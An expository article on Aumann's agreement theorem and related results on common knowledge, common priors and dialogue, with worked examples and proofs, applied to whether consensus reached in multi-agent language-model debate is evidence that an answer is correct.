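# Agreement theorems and consensus through repeated dialogue

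## States, information and common knowledge

Agreement theorems are mathematical results about when reasoners who start from the same assumptions must end with the same opinions. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved the first in a 1976 paper, *Agreeing to Disagree*. He showed that if two people begin with identical probabilities and then learn different things, their updated probabilities for an event must be equal once those probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recall that as students they could not believe the result, and neither could their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow.

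Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two such reasoners eventually agree if they take turns announcing their current probabilities and each revises after hearing the other's announcement. This kind of exchange is called a dialogue, and the opinion they end up sharing is called a consensus.

When two reasoners reach a consensus, their shared opinion may reflect all of their combined evidence, in which case an onlooker can trust it as much as if she had gone through all the evidence herself. But they may also agree only because neither has any further reason to change their opinion, even though each still holds something important that the other has never heard. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two reasoners sometimes settle on a different opinion from the one they would have reached by telling each other what they knew.

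The question now has a practical side, because engineers make language models exchange answers until they agree. The procedure is called multi-agent debate, and later work has largely kept the form set out in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Several copies of one model receive the same question and each answers alone. A program then pastes the other copies' answers and reasoning into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated response. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, and Du and colleagues mostly used three copies and two rounds. In one of their examples, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy first answered 225 gems and the other gave the correct total, 595 (175 + 140 + 280). After receiving the other's working, the first copy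 corrected its count of rubies but not of emeralds and changed its answer to 560. A round later it changed to 595. If the answers still differ at the end, a majority vote can decide, as in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025). The debaters can also be different models, as in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where each answers once alone and then revises twice.

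People understandably treat the resulting consensus as a check on the answer. Du and colleagues compare debate to solving an exam problem by two methods and gaining confidence when the results match, or to a biographer checking each fact in several sources. Condorcet's jury theorem offers another reason. It holds that adding competent, independent advisers makes the majority more reliable, and Fujie (2026) applies it to panels of models in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. *HCP-MAD* (2026) treats a match between the first answers of two different models as a sign that an easy question is settled. According to CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem*, the search company Perplexity runs a user's question through three models at once and shows where they agree, as a signal of confidence.

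These arguments all apply to answers that the advisers reached separately, but debaters read each other's answers before they agree. In Fujie's model, independent advisers nearly always split visibly once there are enough of them. Nine independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time will all give the right answer only about 4% of the time. So if nine debaters of that quality regularly finish unanimous, the discussion produced most of the unanimity, and the jury theorem gives no reason to treat it as evidence that they are right. Unanimous debaters can be wrong, as *From Debate to Decision* (2026) reports. Any case for treating consensus after discussion as evidence needs a different argument, and agreement theorems are the obvious candidate. *TRACE* (2026) warns that applying Aumann's theorem to debates among language models is "a modeling assumption, not a theorem". Judging that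 assumption requires understanding the theorem, which takes a few definitions.

### One card, two observers

Someone draws one of four cards, a, b, c or d, with equal chances. Ann and Ben want to know whether the card is a or d. Somebody whispers to Ann whether the card belongs to the pair a, b or to the pair c, d. Somebody else whispers to Ben whether the card is d, and nothing more. (Aumann used this example in 1976, with bare letters instead of cards.)

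A *state of the world* is a full description of one way things could be, including what each reasoner has observed. Here the card determines everything else, including the whispers, so there are four states. An *event* is a set of states, and it happens when the true state is in the set. Ann and Ben are interested in the event $E = \{a, d\}$. The *common prior* is the probability distribution over states that they both start from. It assigns 1/4 to each card, and therefore 1/2 to $E$.

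An *information partition* describes what a reasoner can learn. It divides all the states into cells, which are groups of states that the reasoner cannot tell apart. Ann's partition is $\{a,b\}, \{c,d\}$, and Ben's is $\{a,b,c\}, \{d\}$. If the card is a, Ann learns only that the true state lies in $\{a,b\}$. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997), a survey that shares its title with Aumann's paper, uses an example to show why partitions are the right object. Two scientists agree on seven possible laws of nature and on how likely each one is, and then run different experiments. Before an experiment, a scientist can already list its possible results. Each result would rule out all but a certain group of laws, and these groups are the cells of that scientist's partition.

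Ann also knows that Ben learns whether the card is d, though she may not know which answer he got, and Ben has the corresponding knowledge about her. This follows from the definition of a state, so it needs no separate assumption. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) notes, a complete description of a world includes what each reasoner considers possible there.

*Bayesian updating* means throwing out the states outside one's cell and rescaling the rest so that they add up to one. The result is the *posterior*. In the notation of Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, with $\Pi_i(w)$ for reasoner $i$'s cell at state $w$,

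$$P_{i,w}(E) = \frac{P(E \cap \Pi_i(w))}{P(\Pi_i(w))}.$$

Suppose the card is a. Ann can narrow it down to a and b, one of which belongs to $E$, so her posterior is 1/2. Ben can narrow it down to a, b and c, so his posterior is 1/3.

Ben has reasoned correctly but moved away from the truth, since $E$ happened and he now thinks it less likely than before. A posterior is the right response to the evidence in hand, but that evidence can mislead. The same thing happens to one of the scientists in Bonanno and Nehring's survey. For one of the seven laws, a sound experiment raises the probability of a false hypothesis from 75% to 86%.

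### What they know together

Suppose Ann and Ben told each other what had been whispered to them. Two states would then remain indistinguishable only if neither of them could already tell the states apart. The resulting partition is the *join* of their partitions, and its cells are the nonempty intersections of Ann's cells with Ben's: $\{a,b\}, \{c\}, \{d\}$. The posterior computed from the join is the *pooled posterior*, the probability the reasoners would hold if each revealed all of their information.

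| Card | Ann's posterior for $E$ | Ben's posterior for $E$ | Pooled posterior for $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| c | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| d | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

In the row for c, Ann gives $E$ probability 1/2 and Ben gives it 1/3, but their combined information rules $E$ out, because Ann knows the card is c or d and Ben knows it is not d. No average of 1/2 and 1/3 is 0. This is why the pooled posterior is the natural standard for judging a consensus. It can mislead like any other posterior, but nobody can do better with the group's evidence.

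The *meet* is the finest partition whose cells are unions of Ann's cells and also unions of Ben's, and it determines what is common knowledge between them. To find its cell at the true state, one adds every state that shares a cell with the true state in anybody's partition, then does the same for each state just added, until there are no new states to add. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this reachability. From a, Ann's cell adds b, Ben's cell adds c, and Ann's cell at c adds d, so the meet has a single cell containing all four cards.

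Suppose Ann now tells Ben aloud which pair she heard. Ben's partition becomes $\{a,b\}, \{c\}, \{d\}$, and Ann's stays the same. The join has not changed, because together they hold the same evidence as before, but the meet has split into $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$. In general, conversation does not change the join and can only move the meet closer to it.

### Knowing that the other knows

In these models, a reasoner *knows* an event when her whole cell lies inside it, so that the event happens in every state she considers possible. It follows that she never knows anything false, and that whenever she doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't. These are strong demands, but they make knowledge easy to compute with, because "Ann knows $E$" is then itself a set of states, which Ben can also know or not know.

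An event is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In *Common Knowledge*, Geanakoplos (1992) calls it the limit of a potentially infinite chain of reasoning. The sociologist Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical treatment in 1967, the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical one in 1969, and Aumann arrived at his own definition independently. Aumann's version replaces the infinite list of conditions with a finite test. An event is common knowledge at a state exactly when it contains the cell of the meet that includes that state. Pacuit and Yang state the test using a *self-evident* event, one that everybody knows whenever it happens, so each person's cell lies either entirely inside or entirely outside it. An event is common knowledge when some self-evident event is true and implies it.

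An old puzzle shows that the higher levels of knowledge can affect what people do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's version, in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, is about children with muddy foreheads, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's is about diners at a barbecue. Two of the diners have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone messy has wiped her face. Both messy diners already know that somebody is messy, since each can see the other. Neither moves at the first ring. At the second, both reach for a napkin, because each has worked out that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped hers at the first ring. Without the cook's announcement, neither could reason this way, because neither would know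 that the other knew somebody was messy.

Ann and Ben are in a similar position when the card is a. Ann's posterior is then 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Ann knows Ben's posterior because she considers only a and b possible, and his posterior is 1/3 with either card. Ben knows Ann's because hers is 1/2 whatever the card is. They therefore disagree even though they started from the same prior, reason flawlessly and know each other's posteriors.

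Let $F$ be the event that Ann's posterior is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. We can find where the chain breaks by checking one level of knowledge at a time.

- $F$ is true at a, b and c.
- Ann knows $F$ at a and b. At c she does not, because she cannot exclude d, where Ben's posterior is 1. Ben knows $F$ at a, b and c. So both of them know $F$ at a and b.
- Ann knows that both of them know $F$ at a and b. Ben knows it at no state whatever. His cell is $\{a,b,c\}$, and at c Ann does not know $F$.

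With card a on the table, the statement "Ben knows that Ann knows that Ben's posterior is 1/3" is false. Ben thinks the card might be c. If it were, Ann would have heard "c or d", so she would think Ben might have heard that it is d and be certain of $E$. Every other statement at this level holds. Ann knows that Ben knows both posteriors, and her own posterior is common knowledge because it is the same in all four states.

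Card d breaks the chain even though Ann and Ben both know that the card is not d, because Ben cannot rule out that Ann thinks it might be. In the same way, each messy diner knew there was sauce but could not be sure the other knew. Aumann's theorem applies only when the posteriors are common knowledge, so Ann and Ben can stay at 1/2 and 1/3 for as long as they keep quiet. If Ben said "one third" aloud, Ann would learn nothing new about the card, but it would become common knowledge that the card is not d.

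## Aumann's theorem and its proof

Aumann's 1976 paper is four pages long, and the proof of its theorem takes a few lines. In the theorem, Ann and Ben have a common prior $P$, and every cell of their partitions has positive probability. Let $E$ be any event. If at some state it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for $E$ is $q_A$ and Ben's is $q_B$, then $q_A = q_B$.

To prove it, let $M$ be the cell of the meet that contains the true state.

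1. An event is common knowledge only if it contains all of $M$. So Ann's posterior is $q_A$ at every state in $M$, and Ben's is $q_B$ at every state in $M$.
2. $M$ is a union of Ann's cells, say $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_k$, and these do not overlap.
3. Ann's posterior is $q_A$ in each of them, which means that $P(E \cap A_j) = q_A\,P(A_j)$ for every $j$.
4. Adding these equations up gives $P(E \cap M) = q_A\,P(M)$. Hence $q_A = P(E \mid M)$.
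5. $M$ is also a union of Ben's cells, and the same addition gives $q_B = P(E \mid M)$.

Step 4 is ordinary averaging. If 30% of the people in every district of a city smoke, then 30% of the city smokes. Now suppose Ann and Ben divide the same city into different districts. If the smoking rate is 30% in all of Ann's districts, it can't be 40% in all of Ben's, because the city has only one overall rate.

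The four-card example shows what happens when the premise fails. $M$ contains all four cards, so $P(E \mid M)$ is 1/2. Ann's posterior is 1/2 everywhere, as step 4 requires. Ben's is 1/3 on a cell with probability 3/4 and 1 on a cell with probability 1/4, which also averages to 1/2. But his posterior varies within $M$, so it can differ from Ann's on any particular card.

Ann and Ben's evidence enters the proof only through their partitions, so Ann may have run one experiment and Ben a thousand, or they may have studied different things. The proof requires only that $M$ is a union of cells for both of them, that each person's posterior is constant on $M$, and that steps 4 and 5 use the same $P$. This last requirement is the common prior, which many critics of the theorem dispute. The proof also works for more than two people, since step 5 applies to each of them.

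The proof also shows that the number they agree on is $P(E \mid M)$, the probability that an outsider would give $E$ if she knew only what is common knowledge between Ann and Ben. Anything else either of them knows averages out over $M$.

The proof does not depend on whether $E$ actually happened, so the theorem does not guarantee that the shared opinion is true. In Bonanno and Nehring's story of the two scientists, both start out assigning 75% to a false hypothesis. Their experiments move them to 86% and 71%. They email each other these numbers, revise, and email again, until it is common knowledge that both are at 7/9, about 78%. Both reasoned correctly throughout, yet they ended slightly further from the truth than they began.

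### Tossing the same coin

Aumann's example was a coin of unknown bias. Initially, every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and $E$ is the event that the next toss lands heads. Someone who has seen $h$ heads in $n$ tosses then has the posterior $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Ann tosses the coin once in private and gets heads, so her posterior is 2/3, while Ben's private toss lands tails, so his is 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out how the other's toss landed. Both now know of one head in two tosses, so they revise their posteriors to 1/2.

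Each could infer the other's toss from the other's number only because each knew that the other had tossed exactly once. Aumann then considered the harder case, in which both toss several times and neither knows how many tosses the other had. For a small example, suppose each privately receives either one toss or four, with equal chances. Ann gets four tosses and sees three heads, while Ben gets one toss and sees heads. The formula gives 2/3 for both, and they announce it at the same moment.

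Although their estimates match, each has just learned that the other's tosses also leaned towards heads, so both become more confident. Neither knows whether the other's 2/3 is based on one toss or four. Weighing the two possibilities takes Ann to about 0.710. Ben has less evidence of his own, so he moves further, to about 0.740. If they announce these new numbers, each can tell how many tosses the other had, because someone with four tosses would now be at 0.710 and someone with one would be at 0.740. Between them they have seen four heads in five tosses, so both settle at 5/7, about 0.714.

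So two people can announce the same posterior and then disagree. After the first round, it was common knowledge that both posteriors had been 2/3, but by then both had changed. The theorem covers only posteriors that are common knowledge while people hold them, and showing that dialogue leads to such posteriors requires a separate argument.

### From probabilities to decisions

Language models in a debate usually give answers rather than probabilities, as do doctors recommending a treatment and detectives naming a suspect. The economists Jonathan Cave, in 1983, and Michael Bacharach, in 1985, independently extended Aumann's theorem to such cases. They replaced the posterior with a rule $D$ that assigns a decision to each body of information, and the averaging in step 4 with the *sure-thing principle*.

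The principle comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree* (Samet, 2022) quotes his example of a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he buys without waiting for the result. In terms of states, the principle requires that if $D$ gives the same decision on each of several disjoint events, it also gives that decision on their union.

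Suppose Ann and Ben follow the same rule, the rule obeys the principle, and it is common knowledge that Ann will do $x$ and Ben will do $y$. Ann does $x$ in each of her cells within $M$, so $D(M) = x$. Ben does $y$ in each of his, so $D(M) = y$, and therefore $x = y$. Aumann's theorem is the special case in which the decision is to state the conditional probability of $E$. Giving the most probable answer to a question also obeys the principle, because an answer that is most probable in every cell is most probable in their union.

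In Bacharach's illustration, which Bonanno and Nehring retell, two detectives who trained at the same police school work separately on a murder, under orders not to share information. The night before their decisions are due, they meet and tell each other whom they plan to arrest, but nothing about their clues. If their plans are then common knowledge, they must be planning to arrest the same person.

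In 1990 Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected that such a rule must assign decisions to information that nobody could have. *Agreeing on decisions* (Tarbush 2013) divides the objection into two parts. First, the sure-thing principle applies the rule to unions of a person's own cells. Suppose Ann hears either "a or b" or "c or d". The union of those cells is supposed to represent Ann knowing less, but if she had heard neither, she would know that, and no state in the model describes her hearing neither. Second, both people use the same rule, so it must tell Ann what to do with the information in each of Ben's cells, but she could have that information only if the cell matches one of hers.

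In Moses and Nachum's example, there are two detectives, Columbo and Maigret, and three suspects, A, B and C. Both detectives follow the same procedure. A detective who knows the culprit indicts him. One who has cleared exactly one suspect arrests whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and one who has cleared nobody makes no arrest. Maigret has no clues. Columbo has cleared either B or C, and Maigret knows this but not which one. Columbo will arrest A in either case, so it is common knowledge that he will arrest A and that Maigret will arrest nobody.

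The theorem still holds, but only on a technicality. If the states record what Columbo has found out, the procedure violates the sure-thing principle, since it prescribes an arrest in each of Columbo's two cells but not in their union. But that union is Maigret's information, and it makes no sense to ask what Columbo would do with it, because he would have to know both that he had cleared one of the two men and that he had cleared neither.

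Suppose the three suspects are equally likely to be guilty, and that when A is guilty Columbo is as likely to clear B as C. Columbo's posterior for A's guilt is then 1/3 whichever man he clears, and so is Maigret's, as Aumann's theorem requires. The man Columbo has neither cleared nor arrested is twice as likely to be guilty as A. The two detectives agree on the probability that A is guilty but still act differently, because the procedure bases an arrest on whether a detective has cleared anybody rather than on how likely the suspect is to be guilty. Following the same procedure therefore does not guarantee the same decision, even when people know each other's plans perfectly.

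Several authors have tried to repair the theorem so that it never refers to impossible information. In *Agreeing to disagree: The non-probabilistic case*, Samet (2010) compares two people's knowledge in the same state instead of one person's knowledge in different states. If Ann knows that Ben knows everything she does, and also knows his decision, she should decide the same. Maigret violates this requirement because he knows that Columbo is better informed and still declines to copy him.

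The requirement does not apply when neither person is known to be better informed, which is the usual situation in a disagreement. Samet therefore imagines adding a third detective, E. P. Dummy, who never knows anything the others don't. Samet assumes that Dummy could be given decisions that also meet the requirement. Suppose Dummy knows exactly what is common knowledge between Ann and Ben. If their decisions are common knowledge, Dummy knows both decisions and knows that Ann and Ben are each better informed than he is. He must therefore make the same decision as each of them, which is possible only if Ann and Ben have made the same decision.

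Samet's 2022 paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for agreeing to disagree to be impossible. Suppose Ann would decide the same way in any of several situations. Then her decision must rest on what she knows in all of them, and anything she knows in only some of them is irrelevant. If Ben's decision rests in the same way on exactly that knowledge, he should decide as she does. Tarbush stays closer to Savage's businessman example and adds counterfactual states, in which a person imagines knowing less than she does. Aumann and Hart's *Agreeing on Decisions* reformulates the principle in a way meant to avoid the flaw and make clear when the principle applies.

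These results imply that two debaters who announce answers could disagree indefinitely if both follow the detectives' procedure, giving no answer until they have ruled something out and then naming the first remaining option. Debaters who always give the most probable answer avoid this risk.

### When common knowledge is only approximate

People mishear numbers and doubt whether others are paying attention, so their posteriors are rarely common knowledge in the strict sense. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, showed that small doubts allow only small disagreements. This matters because the theorem would have little practical use if it failed at the slightest doubt.

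Monderer and Samet replaced knowledge with strong belief. Ann *p-believes* an event if her posterior for it is at least $p$. An event $Z$ is *evident p-belief* if everybody p-believes it whenever it happens. An event $C$ is *common p-belief* at a state if some evident p-belief event $Z$ includes that state and everybody p-believes $C$ whenever $Z$ happens. This is the earlier test for common knowledge with "p-believes" in place of "knows". Monderer and Samet proved that if two people's posteriors are common p-belief, they differ by at most $2(1-p)$. Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, lowered the bound to $1-p$. For example, posteriors that are common 0.9-belief can differ by at most 10 percentage points, rather than 20. When $p$ is one half or less, Neeman's bound still excludes some disagreements, while the earlier bound excludes none.

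Neeman's argument is a looser version of Aumann's. Let $S_A$ be the set of states where Ann p-believes $Z$, and $S_B$ the set where Ben does. Each is a union of that person's own cells, so averaging as before gives $q_A = P(E \mid S_A)$ and $q_B = P(E \mid S_B)$. Under common knowledge, both people average over the same set $M$. Here the two sets can differ, but their overlap contains at least a fraction $p$ of the probability of each. Let $m = P(E \mid S_A \cap S_B)$. Then $q_A$ is at least $pm$, even if $E$ never happens in the rest of $S_A$, and at most $pm + (1-p)$, even if $E$ always happens there. The same bounds apply to $q_B$, so the two posteriors lie in an interval of length $1-p$.

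No better general bound is possible, as Neeman shows with a three-state example. For $p = 0.9$, states 1, 2 and 3 have prior probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Ann cannot tell state 1 from state 2, and Ben cannot tell state 2 from state 3. The event is $\{1, 2\}$, and the true state is 2. Ann is certain of the event, and Ben gives it probability 0.9. Each also gives probability 0.9 to state 2, the only state where they hold these posteriors. Their posteriors are therefore common 0.9-belief, and they differ by 0.1, the most the bound allows.

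People also tend to give rough figures such as "around 70%". *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) covers posteriors known only to lie within ranges. If it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior lies in one range and Ben's in another, the two ranges must overlap. For instance, it cannot be common knowledge that Ann's posterior is between 60% and 70% and Ben's is between 80% and 90%.

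Their main result allows for two kinds of error. There must be an event $B$ that each person can nearly recognise, in the sense that some event she can recognise exactly differs from $B$ by at most a fraction $\delta$ of $B$'s probability. The posteriors must lie in the stated ranges throughout $B$, except on a fraction of at most $\varepsilon$. Provided that $3\delta + 2\varepsilon \le 1$, the gap between the two ranges is then at most

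$$\frac{2\delta + \varepsilon}{1 + \delta}.$$

When both errors are 1%, the ranges can be about three percentage points apart. Unlike the earlier results, this one also covers models with a continuum of states, where any exact posterior typically has probability zero.

### Bets, trades and knowing that you agree

Aumann's theorem has a well-known consequence in economics. Suppose Ann and Ben are considering a bet, both care only about expected winnings, and it is common knowledge that both expect to gain. Ann then expects to gain in each of her cells within $M$, so by averaging she expects to gain on $M$ as a whole, and so does Ben. This is impossible, since every dollar she wins is a dollar he loses. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's *no-trade theorem* (1982) extends the idea to markets. If traders have already reached an efficient allocation of goods, and some of them then receive private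 information, it cannot be common knowledge that they are all willing to make a further trade. Real markets have an enormous volume of speculative trade, which suggests that some premise fails there, perhaps common knowledge of rationality. Although posteriors that are nearly common knowledge must be close together, Neeman (1996), in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*, shows that if traders have even slight doubts about each other's rationality, arbitrarily large trades can be common p-belief for $p$ close to 1.

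Aumann showed that a disagreement cannot be common knowledge. In *Agreeing to agree*, Lehrer and Samet (2011) asked when an agreement can be. Suppose each of two firms is making either a profit or a loss and knows only its own result, and the four possible states are equally likely. Whatever its own result, each firm gives probability 1/2 to the event that their results match, so it is common knowledge that they agree. This is impossible for the event that the first firm is losing money and the second is profitable. Neither firm's result is ever common knowledge, so a posterior that is common knowledge would have to be the same in all four states. But the first firm gives this event probability 0 if it is profitable and 1/2 if it is losing money.

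Two people can have common knowledge that they assign an event the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1, only if it is common knowledge that neither can tell whether the event happened. When the number of states is finite, this condition is also sufficient for some common prior to produce such an agreement. With infinitely many states, it is not sufficient. Suppose each firm's profit can be any whole number, positive or negative, and consider the event that the second firm earned more. It is common knowledge that neither firm can tell whether this happened, because the other's profit could always be higher or lower than its own. Yet Lehrer and Samet prove that no common prior allows the firms to have common knowledge that they agree on a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for this event.

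The full condition is that there must be some finite set of states where it is common knowledge that neither person can tell whether the event happened, and where this would stay true if somebody announced that the true state was in the set. For the event that the second firm earned more, every finite set fails. When the first firm sees the highest profit it has anywhere in the set, it can be unable to tell only if the set includes a state where the second firm earned even more. But after the announcement, the second firm would see that larger profit and know it had earned more. The event that both firms earned the same meets the condition. If somebody announces that each firm earned either 0 or 1, neither can tell whether their profits match, and if the four combinations are equally likely, both firms assign a probability of 1/2 to a match.

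## The theorem's premises and the objections to them

Scientists can argue for decades, and jurors for weeks, without reaching agreement. Each knows what the others think, and Aumann's theorem seems to imply that at least one of them is irrational. But the theorem is only about probabilities, and applying it to people takes several premises:

1. Rational people have the same prior.
2. They update it by Bayes' rule on what they learn.
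3. What they learn is true, and they always know what they know and what they don't.
4. All of this is common knowledge among them, including which prior they share.
5. They are talking about the same event.
6. Once they have honestly told each other their opinions, those opinions are common knowledge.

It follows that rational people who have honestly told each other their opinions cannot still disagree.

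Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, use a version of this argument against people who disagree. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, argues in the opposite direction that apparently rational people cannot all have the same prior, because they openly disagree all the time. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that disagreement does not prove that people have different priors, because the argument also needs the other premises, some of which people rarely state.

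The last premise is less controversial than the others. Aumann thought it easy to satisfy, because two people who trust each other can make their posteriors common knowledge by telling each other what they are. Perfect common knowledge may be rare, and people have limited time to talk and calculate, but posteriors that are nearly common knowledge must still be close together.

### Must rational people share a prior?

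The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities, a view known as the Harsanyi doctrine. For example, if two jurors hear the same evidence but assign different probabilities to the defendant's guilt, something other than that evidence has influenced at least one of them. It may be something they learned before the trial, but if all their information is identical, the difference looks arbitrary.

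Morris asks why economists accept personal tastes but not personal probabilities. In Savage's theory of rational choice, a person's choices reveal both, and the theory doesn't require two people to share either. One reason to treat them differently is that probabilities, unlike tastes, are about facts, but the facts don't determine what probabilities people should start with. Suppose Ann begins by thinking a hypothesis as likely as not, Ben gives it odds of 1 to 4, and both then see evidence that is 16 times as likely if the hypothesis is true. By Bayes' rule, Ann moves to 16 to 1, or about 94%, and Ben to 4 to 1, or 80%. More evidence of this kind would bring both close to certainty, but Ann's odds would always be four times Ben's.

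Hellman describes a more practical defence of common priors, which is that economists who let priors differ can explain almost any outcome. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, agree that differing priors place almost no constraint on how people's beliefs relate to each other, but *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects the claim that anything can happen when priors differ. Even if the claim is true, it is a reason for economists to prefer certain models, and it doesn't show that rational people share a prior.

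Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, questioned whether the common prior premise means anything. On one reading, the prior is what Ann and Ben believed before either had any private information. Gul calls this reading un-Bayesian and finds the common prior problematic under it. Two adults arguing about politics have also never been without private information. On another reading, the states only describe what Ann and Ben believe now, about the world and about each other's beliefs. But then there was no earlier stage for a prior to describe, so it is unclear what someone who accepts a common prior is accepting.

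In his 1998 reply, Aumann restated Harsanyi's idea that differences in probabilities should reflect only differences in information. Other economists answered Gul by defining a common prior in terms of present beliefs. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann gives an event a 70% probability and Ben gives it 40%. An outsider could charge Ann 65 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and buy an identical ticket from Ben for 45 cents. Ann and Ben would both expect to gain, and the outsider would make 20 cents whatever happened. As Lederman explains, Yossi Feinberg showed in 2000 that, under certain conditions, people's beliefs could have come from a common prior exactly when their expectations agree in a way that rules out such sure profits. Bonanno and Nehring prove a related result, that two people's beliefs fit a common prior, in a weak sense, exactly when the two do not agree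 to disagree about any of a wide class of probabilities, expectations and best choices.

These results give the premise a meaning, but they also make it very similar to the conclusion. Someone who doubts that rational people must agree about one event once their opinions are public is unlikely to accept that they must agree about everything else too.

### Where priors come from

*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) defends common priors. Most people believe that their basic attitudes come from their genes and upbringing, and Hanson argues that this leaves little room for rational people to have different priors.

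Imagine Ann before she has any prior, wondering which one nature will give her and which one it will give Ben. Hanson calls her probabilities at this imaginary stage a *pre-prior*. He requires her actual prior to be what she would get by updating the pre-prior on the priors that nature actually assigned. With $q_A$ for Ann's pre-prior and $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the two priors, the condition is

$$q_A(E \mid p_A, p_B) = p_A(E).$$

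Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose Ann's prior probability that it is infinite is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.3. By the condition, the imaginary Ann would assign 0.7 to an infinite universe if she learned of this assignment of priors, but 0.3 if she learned that the two priors were swapped. So she must think that the assignment of priors is evidence about the size of the universe. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the actual assignment against the swap must be 49/9, or about 5.4, times as high if the universe is infinite as if it is finite.

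This is hard to believe if the priors came from genes. Under the usual rules of inheritance, a gene for optimism is as likely to go to Ann's sister as to Ann, and the size of the universe has no effect on who gets it. The condition also implies that once Ann knows her own prior, she can learn nothing more about the universe from Ben's, and Ben must believe the same about Ann's prior once he knows his own. If they both think their priors arose in the same way, they cannot satisfy the condition and keep different priors.

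Hanson's argument isn't circular, because it never assumes that Ann and Ben have the same pre-prior, but it does depend on the condition linking priors to pre-priors. Someone who thinks that reasoning has to start somewhere can refuse to have beliefs about an imaginary stage before the start, much as Gul objected to an imaginary prior stage. The argument also lets people keep different priors if they disagree about where those priors came from, for instance because one of them claims a special insight into the truth. Copies of one language model have the same origin, but that alone doesn't establish that they share a prior.

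### Talking with different priors

In *Public Disagreement*, Sethi and Yildiz (2009) study what happens when people with different priors talk honestly. Each person has a prior estimate of some quantity and receives a private, imprecise signal about it. Then, in each round of dialogue, everyone announces an estimate at the same time.

Suppose Ann's prior estimate is 2, Ben's is 6, each receives a signal of 4, and a signal is as precise as a prior. Ann announces 3 and Ben announces 5. If they know each other's priors, they can work out each other's signals, and each then averages their own prior with the two signals. Ann ends at about 3.3 and Ben at about 4.7. The gap has shrunk from 4 to about 1.3, and it will not shrink further because they have shared all their information.

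People do worse, on average, if they don't know each other's priors. When Ben hears Ann announce 3, he can't tell whether she started with a low estimate or received a low signal. If people's priors are statistically independent, later announcements don't help, so some information stays private. In a large group that shares a fixed amount of information, people end up disagreeing about as much as if they had never received or discussed any. But if each person's prior is correlated with somebody else's, repeated announcements nearly always reveal all the signals eventually. Ann's response to Ben's estimate shows what she believes about his prior, which reveals her own.

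Sethi and Yildiz's main example of public disagreement is the murder trial of O. J. Simpson. Before the verdict, 70% of white respondents and 12% of Black respondents to one survey thought he was guilty or probably guilty. After the verdict, when news reports had shown how differently the two groups reacted, the figures were 63% and 15%, so the gap had narrowed only from 58 to 48 percentage points.

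People in the model treat their own prior as informative about the quantity and everyone else's as uninformative. Hanson's condition requires this asymmetry, and he would ask what justifies it. Sethi and Yildiz answer that people consider different historical facts relevant, so each person thinks the others' priors rest partly on irrelevant facts. Hanson could reply that people's sense of what is relevant also has an origin.

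### What people know about each other's reasoning

Even people with the same prior can agree to disagree. Lederman shows this with examples in which everyone reasons correctly in the actual state, but it is not common knowledge that they do.

In one example, Ann and Ben consider the roll of a fair die. They both start by giving each number a probability of 1/6, and this is common knowledge. Ann then learns whether the roll is at most 3, and Ben learns whether it is at most 2. The event in question is that the roll is 1 or 6, and the die lands on 1. After updating correctly, Ann considers 1, 2 and 3 possible and gives the event a probability of 1/3, while Ben considers 1 and 2 possible and gives it 1/2.

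But Ben would have made a mistake if the roll had been 3 or more. He should then have given 3, 4, 5 and 6 a probability of 1/4 each, but he would have given 6 a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. His probability for the event would have been 1/2 in that case too. Ann's would have been 1/3 for any roll, because exactly one of her three remaining numbers is always 1 or 6. So it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior is 1/3 and Ben's is 1/2.

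If Ben always updated correctly, he would say 1/4 whenever the roll was 3 or more. When he said 1/2, Ann would then know that the roll was 1 or 2, and she would move to 1/2 herself. But Ben would have said 1/2 even if the roll had been 3 or more, so she learns nothing from his answer. They disagree because, as far as Ann knows, Ben might have made a mistake, even though he didn't.

Cowen and Hanson argue that small doubts of this kind permit only small disagreements. The example fits this claim, because Ann gives a probability of 1/3 to a roll of 3, in which case Ben would be reasoning badly. But people who disagree about politics or religion often seriously doubt each other's reasoning, and this reply doesn't cover those disagreements.

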